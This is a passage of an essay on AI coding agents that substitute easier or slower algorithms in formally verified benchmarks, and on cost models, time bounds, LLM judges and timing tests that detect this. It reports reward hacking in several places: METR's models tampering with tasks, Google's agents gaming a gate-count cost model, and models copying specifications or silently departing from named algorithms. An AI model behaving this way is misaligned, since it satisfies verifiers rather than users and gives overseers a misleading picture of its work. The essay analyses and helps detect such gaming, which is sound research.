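Edmonds–Karp finishes after two paths, sending 100,000 units through A and then 100,000 through B. A program that chooses its paths badly might send one unit from S through A and B to T, then send one unit from S to B, cancel the unit going from A to B, and redirect that unit from A straight to T. If it kept repeating these two steps, it would need 200,000 paths. Both programs return a flow of 200,000, and Zhao and colleagues' specification accepts either.

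A model that submitted the second program would have ignored an instruction. Zhao and colleagues use the word "game" for this kind of behavior, in which models try to pass the verifier but fail to follow the prompt. Such a model has not satisfied even the literal task statement, which names the algorithm, but only the part of it that the verifier checks.

The benchmark's AI judge has instructions to reject built-in sorting routines, but the general prompt for the models forbids only ways of bypassing the verifier, such as assuming the claim they are supposed to prove. Unless the task description also rules out built-in routines, a model that calls one breaks a rule it never received, which is hard to call gaming.

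Ye and colleagues' paper describes the task as writing code for every function and proving every specification. It does not include the agents' instructions, so it is unclear whether those instructions mentioned efficiency. The agents may still have had hints, because names in the code of several Vero projects contain the project's name. If munkres follows the same pattern, its agents saw the word "munkres", another name for the Hungarian algorithm. The name suggests what kind of program the author had in mind, though it is not a request for one.

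Ye and colleagues write that the strongest agents "exploit" their freedom to choose an algorithm, but also that each substitution is "behaviorally correct rather than a shortcut". These descriptions seem compatible given what the rest of the paper suggests they mean by a shortcut. In a project on Base58, a way of writing data with 58 characters, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) had to show that converting any of the 58 digits to a character and back returns the same digit. It had Lean run compiled code on all 58 cases. The claim is true, but the check relies on Lean's compiler instead of its small kernel, so the grader rejected the proof. The agent failed 28 of the project's 53 specifications because of shortcuts of this kind.

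Vero's grader rejects a true statement about 58 digits and accepts an assignment program that cannot handle 20 workers. This makes sense for finding out whether a proof can be trusted, but much less sense for finding out whether a program is useful. Ye and colleagues treat the loss of speed in sortedcontainers as a limitation of their metric, which certifies only the properties the specifications mention.

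The two teams therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Zhao and colleagues object to substitution because they asked for particular algorithms, whereas Ye and colleagues, as far as their paper shows, asked only for verified code and received it.

The wording of a task can affect what a model does, as well as whether we should call it gaming. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports that, in four scenarios with Anthropic and OpenAI models, behavior resembling reward hacking varied a great deal with the prompt. Asking for efficient code might therefore prevent many substitutions, though these scenarios did not test that on verified programs.

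### Five workers and 5,000

An author may not care about efficiency, may want it without saying so, or may ask for it in words but leave it out of the formal specification. The assignment problem can arise in any of these three cases.

Suppose a manager must match five workers with five jobs. There are 120 permutations, and a computer can try them all in well under a millisecond. The agents' program is less than half as long as the reference implementation, is easier to read, and comes with a complete proof. The manager loses nothing by using it. Substitution is the better engineering decision here, and the argument that it is gaming fails at the second premise.

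With 5,000 workers, the Hungarian algorithm needs about 125 billion steps, or about two minutes at a billion steps per second. The number of permutations has 16,326 digits, so the permutation search would finish eventually, as the specification requires, but far too late for anyone to see the result. If the project contains a sample file with 5,000 workers, the agent has good reason to expect the author to reject the permutation search, even if nobody mentioned speed. If the agent has no information about size, it cannot tell which of the two managers it is working for.

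Sometimes the formal specification itself contains evidence of what its author wants. Zhao and colleagues' specification for maximum flow allows networks of up to 1,000 points. The limit is probably there to keep the numbers within the range of a machine integer, but it also makes a 1,000-point network a valid input, so an agent can infer that the author doesn't want a program that needs centuries to process one.

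If the author asks in words for a program that can handle 5,000 workers, the permutation search violates that instruction, even though the verifier cannot check it. An author may also ask for the Hungarian algorithm by name for reasons other than speed, such as to teach it or to test whether a model can verify it, and then even an equally fast alternative would be the wrong program.

### A sorting library

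Someone writing a general-purpose library cannot know how people will use it. Sorting a million numbers in random order takes about 250 billion comparisons with insertion sort and about 20 million with merge sort. Programmers reasonably expect a library's sorting function to work on long lists, so the person who writes the library should not have to spell this out. That expectation does not apply to a private function that only ever sorts the ten items on a menu.

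GPT-5.5 used a linear scan and an insertion sort in its version of sortedcontainers, a library of this kind. Ye and colleagues say this code is not a drop-in replacement for the original, and that running time is the most consequential property that such a library's specifications can leave out.

The case for calling this gaming is fairly strong, because fast lookup is one of the main reasons to keep a list sorted, and a linear scan works on an unsorted list too. The case against is that the benchmark's score did not depend on speed and no one was going to use the agent's library.

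### Code whose timing leaks secrets

A function's running time can matter even when it doesn't need to be fast. Suppose a server protects its messages with a secret 16-byte code and has to check the code on each incoming message. The specification requires the checking function to return true exactly when the message's code equals the correct one.

The simplest program compares the codes byte by byte and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can measure its running time precisely enough can tell how many bytes at the start of a guess are right, and so work out the code one byte at a time. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, although the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to get a clear measurement. Without the leak, the attacker would have to search 2¹²⁸ possible codes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

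Programmers avoid the leak by always comparing all 16 bytes and recording whether any pair differed. A proof about this version needs the invariant that the record shows no difference exactly when all the pairs so far were equal. A proof about the version that stops early needs only a direct induction. If the safe version is the reference, replacing it with the version that stops early meets all five conditions for substitution.

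In this example the substitute is faster than the reference, so an instruction to write efficient code would only encourage the substitution. The substitution is also not noticeable in ordinary use, whereas anyone who runs the permutation search on 20 workers will soon notice the problem.

The contract view depends on the author knowing best what the program needs, which may not be true here. Almost nobody running such a server would accept the leaky version after hearing about the attack, but many people would not know to forbid it, and a capable coding model probably does know. The leaky version would be acceptable for comparing two file names, but if the context shows that the function handles secret codes, the model has no good excuse for leaving out the protection.

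### Whether the agent tells the user

An agent can avoid much of this trouble with one sentence, such as "This program tries every assignment, so it is impractical for more than about ten workers." The user can then decide whether to accept the program, ask for a faster one or give the agent more time. The warning is especially useful when the agent does not know how large the inputs will be, because it no longer has to guess.

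When the user has named an algorithm, an agent that substitutes another can report honestly that the work is unfinished instead of silently departing from the instructions. For example, it could say that it failed to verify Edmonds–Karp and is submitting a simpler method. In their general prompts, Zhao and colleagues tell models not to bypass the verifier if they get stuck, but don't say what a model should do if it can verify only a simpler algorithm.

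A disclosure also has to explain why the choice matters. A server's owner who has never heard of timing attacks would learn little from being told that "the comparison stops at the first difference." And disclosure doesn't help if software deploys every program that passes the verifier and no one reads the agent's message.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognize when they have done something their users did not want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or tampering with the task. The models showed awareness that users did not intend these strategies, and disavowed them when asked. But exploiting a bug in scoring code is much more clearly wrong than writing a slow program that gives correct answers, so a model that disavows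 the exploit might defend the slow program.

The models in METR's examples disavowed cheating when asked, which is different from volunteering the information. Nobody appears to have published data on how often coding agents mention a substitution without being asked. Researchers could measure this by giving agents tasks that name an algorithm, finding the submissions that use a different one, and counting how many of the agents' final messages mention the change.

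## Writing running time into the specification

Binary search and the linear scan always return the same outputs, so adding another condition on outputs can't rule out the slower one. An author who wants to require speed formally can make each program also return the number of steps it took.

To count steps we need a cost model, a rule for which operations count as a step. A simple one for searching counts comparisons with the target. Here is the linear scan again, written to return both a position and a number of comparisons:

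```
scan(t, list):
    if list is empty:
        return (0, 0)
    x = first element of list
    rest = everything after x
    if x < t:
        (position, steps) = scan(t, rest)
        return (position + 1, steps + 1)
    else:
        return (0, 1)
```

For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and a target of 10, this program returns (4, 5). Binary search, changed in the same way, returns (4, 3). The two are now different functions, and a specification can accept one and reject the other. It keeps the old condition on the position and adds a bound:

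> There are numbers c and d such that, for every non-empty sorted list of length n and every target, the search makes at most c·log n + d comparisons.

Binary search meets the bound with c = 1 and d = 1 when logarithms are base 2. Each comparison at least halves the search window, so it makes at most log n, rounded down, plus 1 comparisons. For n = 1,000,000, log n is about 19.9, so binary search makes at most 20 comparisons. The linear scan makes a million if every element is less than the target.

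Larger constants do not rescue the scan. With c = 50,200, the bound for a million elements is just over a million, so the scan fits. For two million elements the bound rises only to about 1,050,000, while the scan may need two million comparisons. Whatever c and d are, a long enough list breaks the bound. (The order of the words matters here. If c and d could change with the list, any program that finishes would pass.)

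An author can also write specific values for c and d into the specification. This is usually wiser, because a program with c equal to a billion satisfies the weaker form.

### Counting steps inside the program

Lean's computer science library, CSLib, uses the method above. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a type called TimeM, whose values are pairs of a result and a time. When one computation follows another, Lean adds their times. The programmer puts a "tick", which adds 1 to the time, on each operation that should count. In the library's merge sort, the only tick is on the comparison of the front elements of the two lists being merged. One theorem states that the output is sorted and is a permutation of the input. Another states that the program makes at most n × log n comparisons on a list of n elements, with the logarithm rounded up.

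This method relies on someone placing the ticks correctly. CSLib's documentation warns that "Time annotations are trusted", meaning that Lean does not check them against what the program does. An agent could leave the ticks out of the linear scan, whose step count would then be 0 for every list and satisfy any bound. This would be closer to cheating than to substitution, because the proof would be valid only for a false count.

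Algolean, a related Lean library, makes the ticks harder to avoid. Its programs can obtain certain information only through queries, and each query adds an amount fixed in advance to the counted running time. A sorting program, for example, has to use a query to find out which of two elements comes first. If the specification requires correct results for every possible ordering, the program cannot sort without making queries, because it has no other access to the ordering. But steps that involve no query are still not counted.

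CSLib's collection of proved time bounds is still at an early stage. In a December 2025 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Sorrachai Yingchareonthawornchai, who helped write the CSLib paper, planned to add binary search, with proofs of its correctness and running time, once TimeM was in place. Barrett and colleagues also plan stricter cost models, including one based on a random-access machine, a simplified computer with numbered memory cells.

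In *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified*, Firsov (2026) has already built such a machine in Lean for one difficult algorithm. The algorithm maintains a sequence as users insert and delete elements, and determines which of two elements comes first. Firsov wrote it in a small language whose interpreter counts every instruction, so a program cannot do uncounted work in a helper function. To trust the count, a reader has to check the 171 lines that make up the interpreter and expression evaluator.

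Even a complete count of steps can mislead if a single step can do too much. Firsov's machine adds or multiplies numbers of any length in one step, which makes the problem easy because there is always room for another label between two existing ones. So Firsov also proved a limit on the size of the numbers. For a run of a million operations, 3,718-bit numbers are enough. An ordinary processor handles 64 bits at a time, so one counted step may still stand for dozens of real ones.

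### Time credits

A time credit is permission to take one step. The precondition of a program includes a number of credits, each step uses one up, and the proof has to show that the program never runs out. So a program that starts with k credits takes at most k steps.

For binary search, we start with log n, rounded down, plus 1 credits, and spend one per comparison. The proof needs one more clause in the invariant:

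> If the window has w ≥ 1 elements, at least ⌊log w⌋ + 1 credits remain.

Halving the window lowers log w by 1, which frees one credit for the comparison. When the window has one element, the last comparison uses the last credit. The same method fails for the linear scan, which would run out of credits after checking 20 of a million elements.

A proof can also save unused credits from fast operations and use them for a slow one later. This is useful for splay trees, search trees that rearrange themselves with every lookup. A single lookup can be slow, but a long series is fast on average. In *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle*, Zhan and Haslbeck (2018) used time credits to prove the correctness and running time of a fast method for multiplying large numbers, an algorithm that finds the median, and splay trees. They automated much of the reasoning about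 credits. Isabelle has therefore supported proofs of this kind for at least eight years.

*A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) uses separate credits for work, the total number of steps on all processors, and span, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. One example merges two sorted sequences, of lengths n and m, by taking the middle element of the first, finding its place in the second by binary search, and merging the two halves in parallel. The specification allows 11(n + m) work credits. With a million elements in each sequence, that is 22 million, but the span is only 1,764 plus the length below which the program stops splitting. A linear scan in place of the binary search could need a million steps in a row before the first split.

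### Certificates for cost bounds

*CROSSCHECK I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) separates finding a time bound from checking it. Each instruction has a weight, ideally an upper limit on its running time. The weights of consecutive instructions add up, a branch has the weight of its heavier side, and a loop's weight is at most the number of passes times the weight of one pass.

A certificate bounds the number of passes through a loop by giving a potential, a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot go below zero. For a loop that moves a position i through a list of length n, the potential could be n − i. It starts at n and falls by 1 each time, so there are at most n passes. If each pass has a weight of 4, the loop's total weight is at most 4n, plus the weight of the final test.

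The certificate also contains multipliers that show why each inequality in the argument holds. For example, multiplying x ≤ 2 by 2 and y ≤ 3 by 3, then adding the results, gives 2x + 3y ≤ 13. A checker only has to repeat this arithmetic with whole numbers. Dall'Olio proved in Lean that if the checker accepts a certificate, the certificate's bound holds for every run of the program. An agent could therefore use any method to find a certificate without anyone having to trust the agent.

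The bounds in CrossCheck's certificates can be linear or quadratic in a function's inputs. A quadratic bound would exclude a sorting program that tries every permutation. But the checker cannot express the logarithmic bound c·log n + d, so it could not require binary search instead of a linear scan.

### Quantum programs with a proved cost

The clearest case of AI agents working under a formal cost requirement comes from quantum computing. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google wrote Lean specifications for five problems and had agents running on Gemini 4 fill in the blanks. For a physics simulation, the blanks were the quantum circuit, the number of extra qubits it used, its claimed cost, and proofs that both the circuit and the cost were right. (Qubits are the quantum equivalent of bits.)

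For four of the problems, the basic measure of efficiency was the number of qubits times the number of T gates, a kind of operation that takes many resources to perform reliably. A circuit in this library is a list of operations, and Lean counts the T gates in the list, so the count doesn't depend on ticks that an agent could leave out.

The researchers told the agents to lower the cost. Teams of agents shared their best verified solutions on a wiki, which by default accepted a new solution only if its cost was at least 5% lower. The agents therefore built on programs selected for lower cost, though the paper does not describe training the models to reduce it.

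| Problem | Reduction in cost from the best earlier method |
|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 2.49 times |

In the fusion result, the agents chose a harder algorithm because it needed fewer resources to run. Their circuit moves the electrons onto a grid of points in space, where the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two electrons at each point. It takes 12.8 times fewer steps than the earlier method, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. An agent that got credit only for a correct circuit would have had no reason to choose the harder algorithm.

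But some agents gamed the cost model too. They exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, another kind of operation, and lowered the official cost without improving the circuit. The verifier could not catch this because the agents had satisfied the specification as written, so the specification had to change. Shirobokov and colleagues also note that qubits times T gates only approximates what a real machine would need. This matters less for the three scientific simulations, because the new circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates.

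### Longer proofs and missing cost models

Suppose Vero's munkres project had required at most 100·n³ steps. With nine workers, the limit would be 72,900 steps, so the program that three agents submitted would fail because it checks all 362,880 permutations. To pass, an agent would have to prove that a fast algorithm finds the lowest cost, and all four agents failed to prove that for the reference code. Rather than producing faster programs, a time bound would probably have reduced the number of projects those models solved in 90 minutes.

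Limiting the number of passes does not make this easier. The reference code already has such a limit, so it cannot run forever, but an agent still has to prove that the code finds the right answer within that limit. The program suggested earlier, which checks the Hungarian algorithm's answer and falls back on trying permutations, has a similar problem. It is easy to prove correct, but proving its time bound requires proving that it never uses the fallback.

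Firsov's proof follows this second pattern. One version of the algorithm runs a quick check on every risky change and does a slow rebuild if the check fails, which makes correctness comparatively easy to prove. A separate argument about timing then shows that the checks never fail, so the final program leaves the rebuild out. The whole development takes about 78,000 lines of Lean. Writing a proof on paper before the Lean version revealed a running-time bug and two gaps that extensive testing had missed.

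Vero has no time bounds, partly because, according to Ye and colleagues, its source repositories do not provide a cost model. They say that formal cost specifications are possible in principle. A Python library's documentation, for example, may describe lookup as fast without defining what counts as a step. Anyone adding time bounds would have to decide what to count for each project, and a poor choice could reward the wrong program.

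Proved bounds can also be far from real running times. Firsov's theorem allows 1,133,561,742 steps per operation, so at a billion steps per second, one insertion could take more than a second. Firsov says the bound "does not predict running time". A separate, unverified version written for speed takes only a few times as long as a standard search tree to insert an element. The theorem is still useful because it guarantees that the limit does not grow with the length of the sequence.

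### Binary search on a linked list

A cost model that counts only comparisons can make a slow program look fast. A program can go straight to any element of an array, but a Lean list is a chain, so reaching position i means following i links.

Suppose a list has a million elements, all less than the target. The table shows what each search does.

| Program | Comparisons | Links followed |
|---|---|---|
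| Linear scan of a list | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Binary search of a list | 19 | about 18,000,000 |
| Binary search of an array | 19 | none |

Binary search starts at the front of the list each time it needs a middle element. It first follows 500,000 links, then 750,000, then 875,000, and so on. Continuing from the lower end of the window instead could reduce the total to about a million links, the same as the scan, but finding the length of the list beforehand takes another million.

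This affects the sortedcontainers result. Vero's reference function, bisectLeftGo, takes a Lean list and passes the whole list to every recursive call, changing only the ends of the window. Ye and colleagues' excerpt omits the line that reads the middle element, but any method must follow links to reach the middle of a list. Converting the list to an array first would also require going through every element. The binary search in Lean's standard library, in *Init.Data.Array.BinSearch*, works on arrays.

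Ye and colleagues write that GPT-5.5's linear scan replaces logarithmic lookup with linear lookup. This is true compared with the original Python library, whose lists are arrays, and compared with the Lean reference if we count only comparisons. If we also count the links followed, the reference is linear at best, and the agent's scan may well be faster. The reference would be faster only if comparisons were slow, for example between long strings that start the same way. The agent's insertion sort is a clearer loss of speed.

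A specification that limited only comparisons would have excluded the scan and might have forced the agent to write a slower program. If it had also limited how many links the program could follow, it would have excluded the reference solution. The right solution is to store the elements in an array, but an agent can do that only if the project lets it choose the data type.

### What an agent could still give up

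A specification that bounds only running time leaves other resources unlimited, most obviously memory. Firsov's machine creates an array of any size in a single step, so limiting steps doesn't limit memory. A separate theorem limits the size of the main arrays, but it allows up to 40,000 memory cells per element of capacity. A user with a million elements might find that unacceptable, however fast the operations are.

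An agent can also move the work to an operation whose running time the specification doesn't limit. For example, if the specification of a sorted container limits only lookups, the agent can use a very slow method to insert elements. An average-case bound also allows a slow worst case. *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026) proves that randomized quicksort makes 2(n + 1)H − 4n comparisons on average for n distinct elements, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 1,000 elements the average is about 11,000, but an unlucky run can take 499,500.

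One answer is to limit several resources at once, such as time, memory and depth. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, propose typing rules that compute a combined bound, but the published rules can undercount. If a program passes a function to another function that calls it twice, the rules count the passed function's work only once. The paper's main theorem, which covers programs without recursion, therefore fails for such programs. A cost model needs its own checked proof, like the ones Firsov and Dall'Olio give.

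An upper limit is also the wrong tool for the secret 16-byte code described earlier. A comparison that stops at the first difference takes at most 16 steps, just like the safe version. What the author needs is a statement that the number of steps is the same whatever the secret is:

> For every guess x and any two secret codes s and s′, checking x against s takes as many steps as checking x against s′.

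The safe version meets this condition, unlike the leaky one, at least if every counted step takes the same time on the actual processor.

A time bound also doesn't enforce a particular algorithm. Algolean's documentation gives the example of a function named heapsort that implements merge sort. Both algorithms take on the order of n log n steps, so the proofs of correctness and speed would succeed, and only someone who read the code would notice.

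## How benchmarks can detect or permit substitution

A benchmark that requires agents to prove a time bound needs a cost model and must give them time for a harder proof. More simply, designers can write the code themselves, have a person or a model read the agent's code, or time it as it runs. They can also let agents use any algorithm and publish what the agents chose.

### Fixing the code

In proof-only mode an agent can't change the implementation, so it can't substitute an easier algorithm. As far as Ye and colleagues know, every benchmark before Vero that drew on whole software projects was proof-only. RVBench has 755 proof tasks from four Verus projects, VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 from eight, and VeriSoftBench has 500 from Lean projects.

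Scores on fixed code are easier to interpret. Gloeckle and colleagues question Harmonic's reported score of 96.8% on Verina, because a model can solve many Verina tasks by copying an executable specification into its program. But the score matches the proofs about supplied implementations described earlier, since 160 proofs and 23 disproofs cover 96.8% of the 189 tasks. Aristotle did not write those programs, so it had no chance to copy anything. (For the same reason, the score tells us nothing about how well Aristotle writes code.)

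The drawback is that the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can choose a suitable algorithm. Ye and colleagues regard that choice as a basic part of writing verified software, because it affects which proofs are feasible.

A benchmark that gives agents a fixed implementation to verify also keeps that implementation's faults. If a reference implementation has a bug, nobody can prove it correct, so Vero accepts a proof that the reference violates its specifications, and a person then reviews the project. There is no similar remedy for a reference that is correct but slow. In sortedcontainers, for example, agents in proof-only mode have to verify a binary search that may be no faster than a linear scan.

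A benchmark could specify the algorithm but not the code. Wesselink and colleagues did this when they had a person approve pseudocode for each of their 37 algorithms. The benchmark would still have to check that the agent's program follows the pseudocode.

### A judge that reads the program

AlgoVeri, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses a language model for this check. After the verifier accepts a program, the model reads it and judges whether it implements the algorithm that the task describes in words. The benchmark's 77 tasks include heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination.

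The judge's instructions present the program as a student's answer. They explain that the description may require a method that the specification cannot capture, and give the example of a student who submits bubble sort for a quicksort task. The judge must also look for tricks such as empty function bodies and unproved assumptions. The judge writes an analysis and then answers yes or no.

The table shows how many of the 77 tasks two models solved before and after this check. Gemini 3 Flash had up to 15 rounds of repair, and GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, had 8.

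| Model | Language | Verified | Verified and accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny | 43 (55.8%) | 31 (40.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verus | 20 (26.0%) | 19 (24.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lean | 7 (9.1%) | 6 (7.8%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 (49.4%) | 33 (42.9%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 (14.3%) | 9 (11.7%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 (23.4%) | 9 (11.7%) |

In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash verified five more programs than GPT-5.3 Codex, but had two fewer left after the judge's check. In Lean, the judge rejected half of GPT-5.3 Codex's verified programs.

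Rejection rates also differ between models that produce similar numbers of verified programs. With ten attempts at each task, the open-weight models Devstral 2 and Qwen3-Next produced 26 and 27 verified Dafny programs, respectively. The judge rejected 12 of Devstral 2's programs and one of Qwen3-Next's.

The rejected programs include both cheating and simplified algorithms, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of each, so these figures do not show how often models substituted an easier algorithm.

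A benchmark could separate the two kinds of rejection fairly easily. Zhao and colleagues' prompts already list forbidden keywords for each language, such as "assume" in Dafny and "sorry" in Lean, and a text search would find most uses of them. For Lean, the benchmark could add Vero's check on axioms. If it ran these checks first, most of the judge's remaining rejections would be about the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues may also be able to separate the rejections in their existing records, since the judge wrote an analysis of every program.

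A judge that looks for a named algorithm will also reject improvements. If a task asks for a linear search and a model submits a verified binary search, the judge should reject it, even though the program is faster and harder to verify. That is reasonable for a test of whether models can verify particular algorithms. For a benchmark about useful software, it is better to check whether the program's running time grows no faster than the reference's.

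### How accurate the judges are

Zhao and colleagues do not name the model they used as a judge or report how often it agreed with people, though there is some evidence about judges in related tasks.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge to decide whether reported security flaws matched known ones. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 reports. In both disagreements, it rejected a match the annotators had accepted. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole study and found one mistake. However, comparing a report with a known flaw may be easier than recognizing an algorithm.

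*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) tested a task closer to detecting substitution. Gemini 3 Pro judged models' written plans for solving programming-contest problems by comparing them with a correct plan. It agreed strongly with an expert about which plans were correct, but only moderately about finer questions, such as why a plan was wrong. A judge of substitutions mostly faces finer questions, because the verifier has already shown that the program meets its specification.

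Judges may also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often reject correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If AlgoVeri's judge has the same bias, the drop in scores overstates how many programs were unfaithful. For example, if the judge wrongly rejected one faithful program in ten and never accepted an unfaithful one, about 34 of Gemini 3 Flash's 43 verified Dafny programs would be faithful, and about three of the 12 rejections would be mistakes.

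Measuring the judge's accuracy would not be hard. For each of the 77 tasks, someone could write one program that uses the requested algorithm and another that uses an easier one, then count how often the judge misclassifies them.

### Requiring loops

Gloeckle and colleagues use a judge more narrowly, to stop models from copying specifications. Models in their system, WybeCoder, write in Velvet, a language built inside Lean for programs with loops and mutable variables. A Velvet program can call any Lean function, so a model can write a single line that returns the result of a Lean function or of an expression copied from the specification.

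When no rule prohibited substitution, GPT-5 solved 142 of Verina's 189 tasks (75.1%). Gloeckle and colleagues then told the models what counted as a proper program and had a judge enforce that definition. The code that computes the result may use only constant-time operations, so it can't call a library function to process a whole list in one step. GPT-5's score fell to 98 tasks (51.9%).

The rules also made the tasks harder, since a model that would have called a library function now had to write a loop and find an invariant for it. The difference of 44 tasks is therefore not a count of copied specifications. Gloeckle and colleagues reviewed programs by hand and found that the programs followed the rules, but they give no error rate for the judge.

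The rules allow slow algorithms, so a search through every permutation, written with loops, would satisfy them. Gloeckle and colleagues say that the models consistently verified simple brute-force programs but rarely managed tasks that needed dynamic programming (building an answer from stored answers to smaller problems) or heavy changes to arrays. Some programs also ignored the description. In one task that required moving elements within an array, the agent appended elements to an array instead.

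When Gloeckle and colleagues asked for particular sorting algorithms, the models often succeeded with insertion sort, selection sort and bubble sort. They failed with quicksort, heapsort and a version of merge sort with a limit on extra memory. Claude Opus 4.5 verified heapsort only after people had divided it into three parts and written a specification for each, and it used 357 subagents. A model that could choose its own sorting algorithm could have avoided that work by using an easier one, such as insertion sort.

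### Specifications that cannot be run

*CLEVER* tackles copying by changing the specifications. In one of its examples, a program must return true exactly when a list reads the same forwards and backwards and its sum is at most w. When the specification said this in a single runnable expression, GPT-4o copied the expression, and the proof took a few lines. The alternative specification has four conditions:

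- If the result is true, the list reads the same both ways.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list does not read the same both ways, the result is false.
- If the sum is more than w, the result is false.

Given the new specification, GPT-4o wrote its own program, which compared the list with its reverse, and its proof failed. As printed in the paper, though, the new specification never requires the result to be true, because the third condition is equivalent to the first and the fourth to the second. A program that always returns false would therefore satisfy all four conditions.

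In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit the CLEVER benchmark and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 tasks. CLEVER's designers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80 tasks, the cause was a mistake in expressing the logic in Lean, such as writing "P and Q" where the specification needed "if P, then Q". Avoiding runnable expressions probably contributed to the errors, because it makes specifications harder to write and read. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and 15 to review.

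Some tasks cannot be specified without describing an algorithm. The MD5 checksum, a short code computed from a file, is defined by the steps that compute it. CLEVER leaves that task out.

Current agents have little trouble with specifications that can't be run. The best result in the original CLEVER paper was 14 verified programs out of 161, but in the audit by Sosso and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote and verified programs for 72 of the 78 tasks that had no known faults.

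Such specifications also do little to prevent substitution. In munkres, three agents turned a condition that only describes the best assignment into a program that lists every possible assignment.

### Timing programs on growing inputs

A timing test needs inputs of the right size, but it doesn't need a cost model or a judge. The table compares the two growth rates in munkres. Each growth column shows the ratio of a value to the one in the row above.

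| Workers | n³ | Growth | n! | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | | 40,320 | |
| 9 | 729 | 1.42 | 362,880 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.37 | 3,628,800 | 10 |
| 11 | 1,331 | 1.33 | 39,916,800 | 11 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 1.30 | 479,001,600 | 12 |

With eight workers, the permutation search needs about 79 times as many steps as n³. A slow implementation of the Hungarian algorithm could easily need that many, so the two programs might take equally long. A test suite with only small tables would therefore miss the substitution.

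One solution is to measure how running time grows instead of total time. If the running time rises about tenfold from nine workers to ten, the program is not cubic, whatever the speed of the computer. Another is to test a size at which constant factors no longer matter. With 20 workers, n! is about 300 trillion times n³, so a ten-second limit would easily separate the programs. The test should also count running out of memory as a failure, since the agents' program builds the whole list of permutations first.

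Running times distinguish some algorithms more easily than others. If a list doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 elements, the running time grows by a factor of 4 for an n² sort and about 2.1 for an n log n sort, a difference that is easy to detect. For a program that takes on the order of n steps, the factor is 2, and ordinary variation in running times can hide the difference between 2 and 2.1.

A test that can distinguish a linear scan from binary search needs to search the same long array many times, so that creating the array does not take up most of the measured time. At a billion comparisons per second, 10,000 searches of a million-element array could take ten seconds with a linear scan and 0.2 milliseconds with binary search.

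Sometimes a test needs to increase something other than the size of the input. In the four-point maximum-flow example, choosing paths badly is slow because the capacities are large. A test that added more points but kept every capacity at 1 would not expose the problem.

Designers can set the time limit by running the reference on the same computer and allowing, say, ten times as long. This lets agents use a different algorithm if it is fast enough, and treats them fairly when the reference is slow. In sortedcontainers, GPT-5.5's linear scan might well pass, because the reference also has to follow links through a list.

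*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that automatically measures how the running time and memory use of Python programs grow with input size. The tool takes a program and an example input, generates larger inputs in several ways, and records the time and memory each run takes. It then fits standard curves, such as n and n², to the measurements and picks the one that fits best, with a preference for simpler curves. For running time, its answers matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 125 programs. Its answers were about 92% consistent across repeated runs on the same programs. The tool is too unreliable to decide whether a single borderline program passes, but it should be able to distinguish growth rates as different as n³ and n!.

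Chambon and colleagues also asked models to read a program and name its growth rate, which is part of judging substitutions. The best model was right 64% of the time, while always answering "n" would have scored about 40%. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better.

In another of their tests, models had to write programs with a given growth rate. When asked for a program slower than the best known one, reasoning models tended to write the fast one anyway. This suggests that models asked only for code usually write fast programs, at least for contest problems with well-known solutions. If so, the slow programs in Vero are probably related to the proofs or the formal specifications.

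Other benchmarks time AI-written code without asking for proofs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes Mercury, which measures time and memory, and EvalPerf, which uses tasks chosen to strain a program's performance. VeriContest, a benchmark for verified code, applied a one-second time limit only when models wrote programs without proofs.

If agents know the test inputs, they can store the answers in their programs. Proofs make this harder, because the agent must also prove each stored answer correct, but keeping the inputs secret is safer. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) checked agents' Rust programs with tests that the agents never saw. To check the tests, Hickey ran them on 44 programs with deliberate bugs, and the tests caught all 44. Designers could check a timing test in the same way by running it on a few programs that are correct but slow.

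### Permitting substitution and reporting it

If a benchmark is meant to measure how well agents produce any verified program, its designers may not want to exclude substitution, but they can still make it visible.

Vero does this partly by scoring both modes. A gap like the one in munkres, 19 specifications against 12, is a good reason to look at the program, but it doesn't prove substitution, because agents can do better in one mode by chance. Agents can also substitute without leaving a gap, as GPT-5.5 (xhigh) did in the sequences project.

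The gap is also more informative for individual specifications than for whole projects. In 116 of Vero's 172 agent-project pairs, the agent did not fully solve the project in either mode, so comparing solved projects would show no difference between the modes for those pairs.

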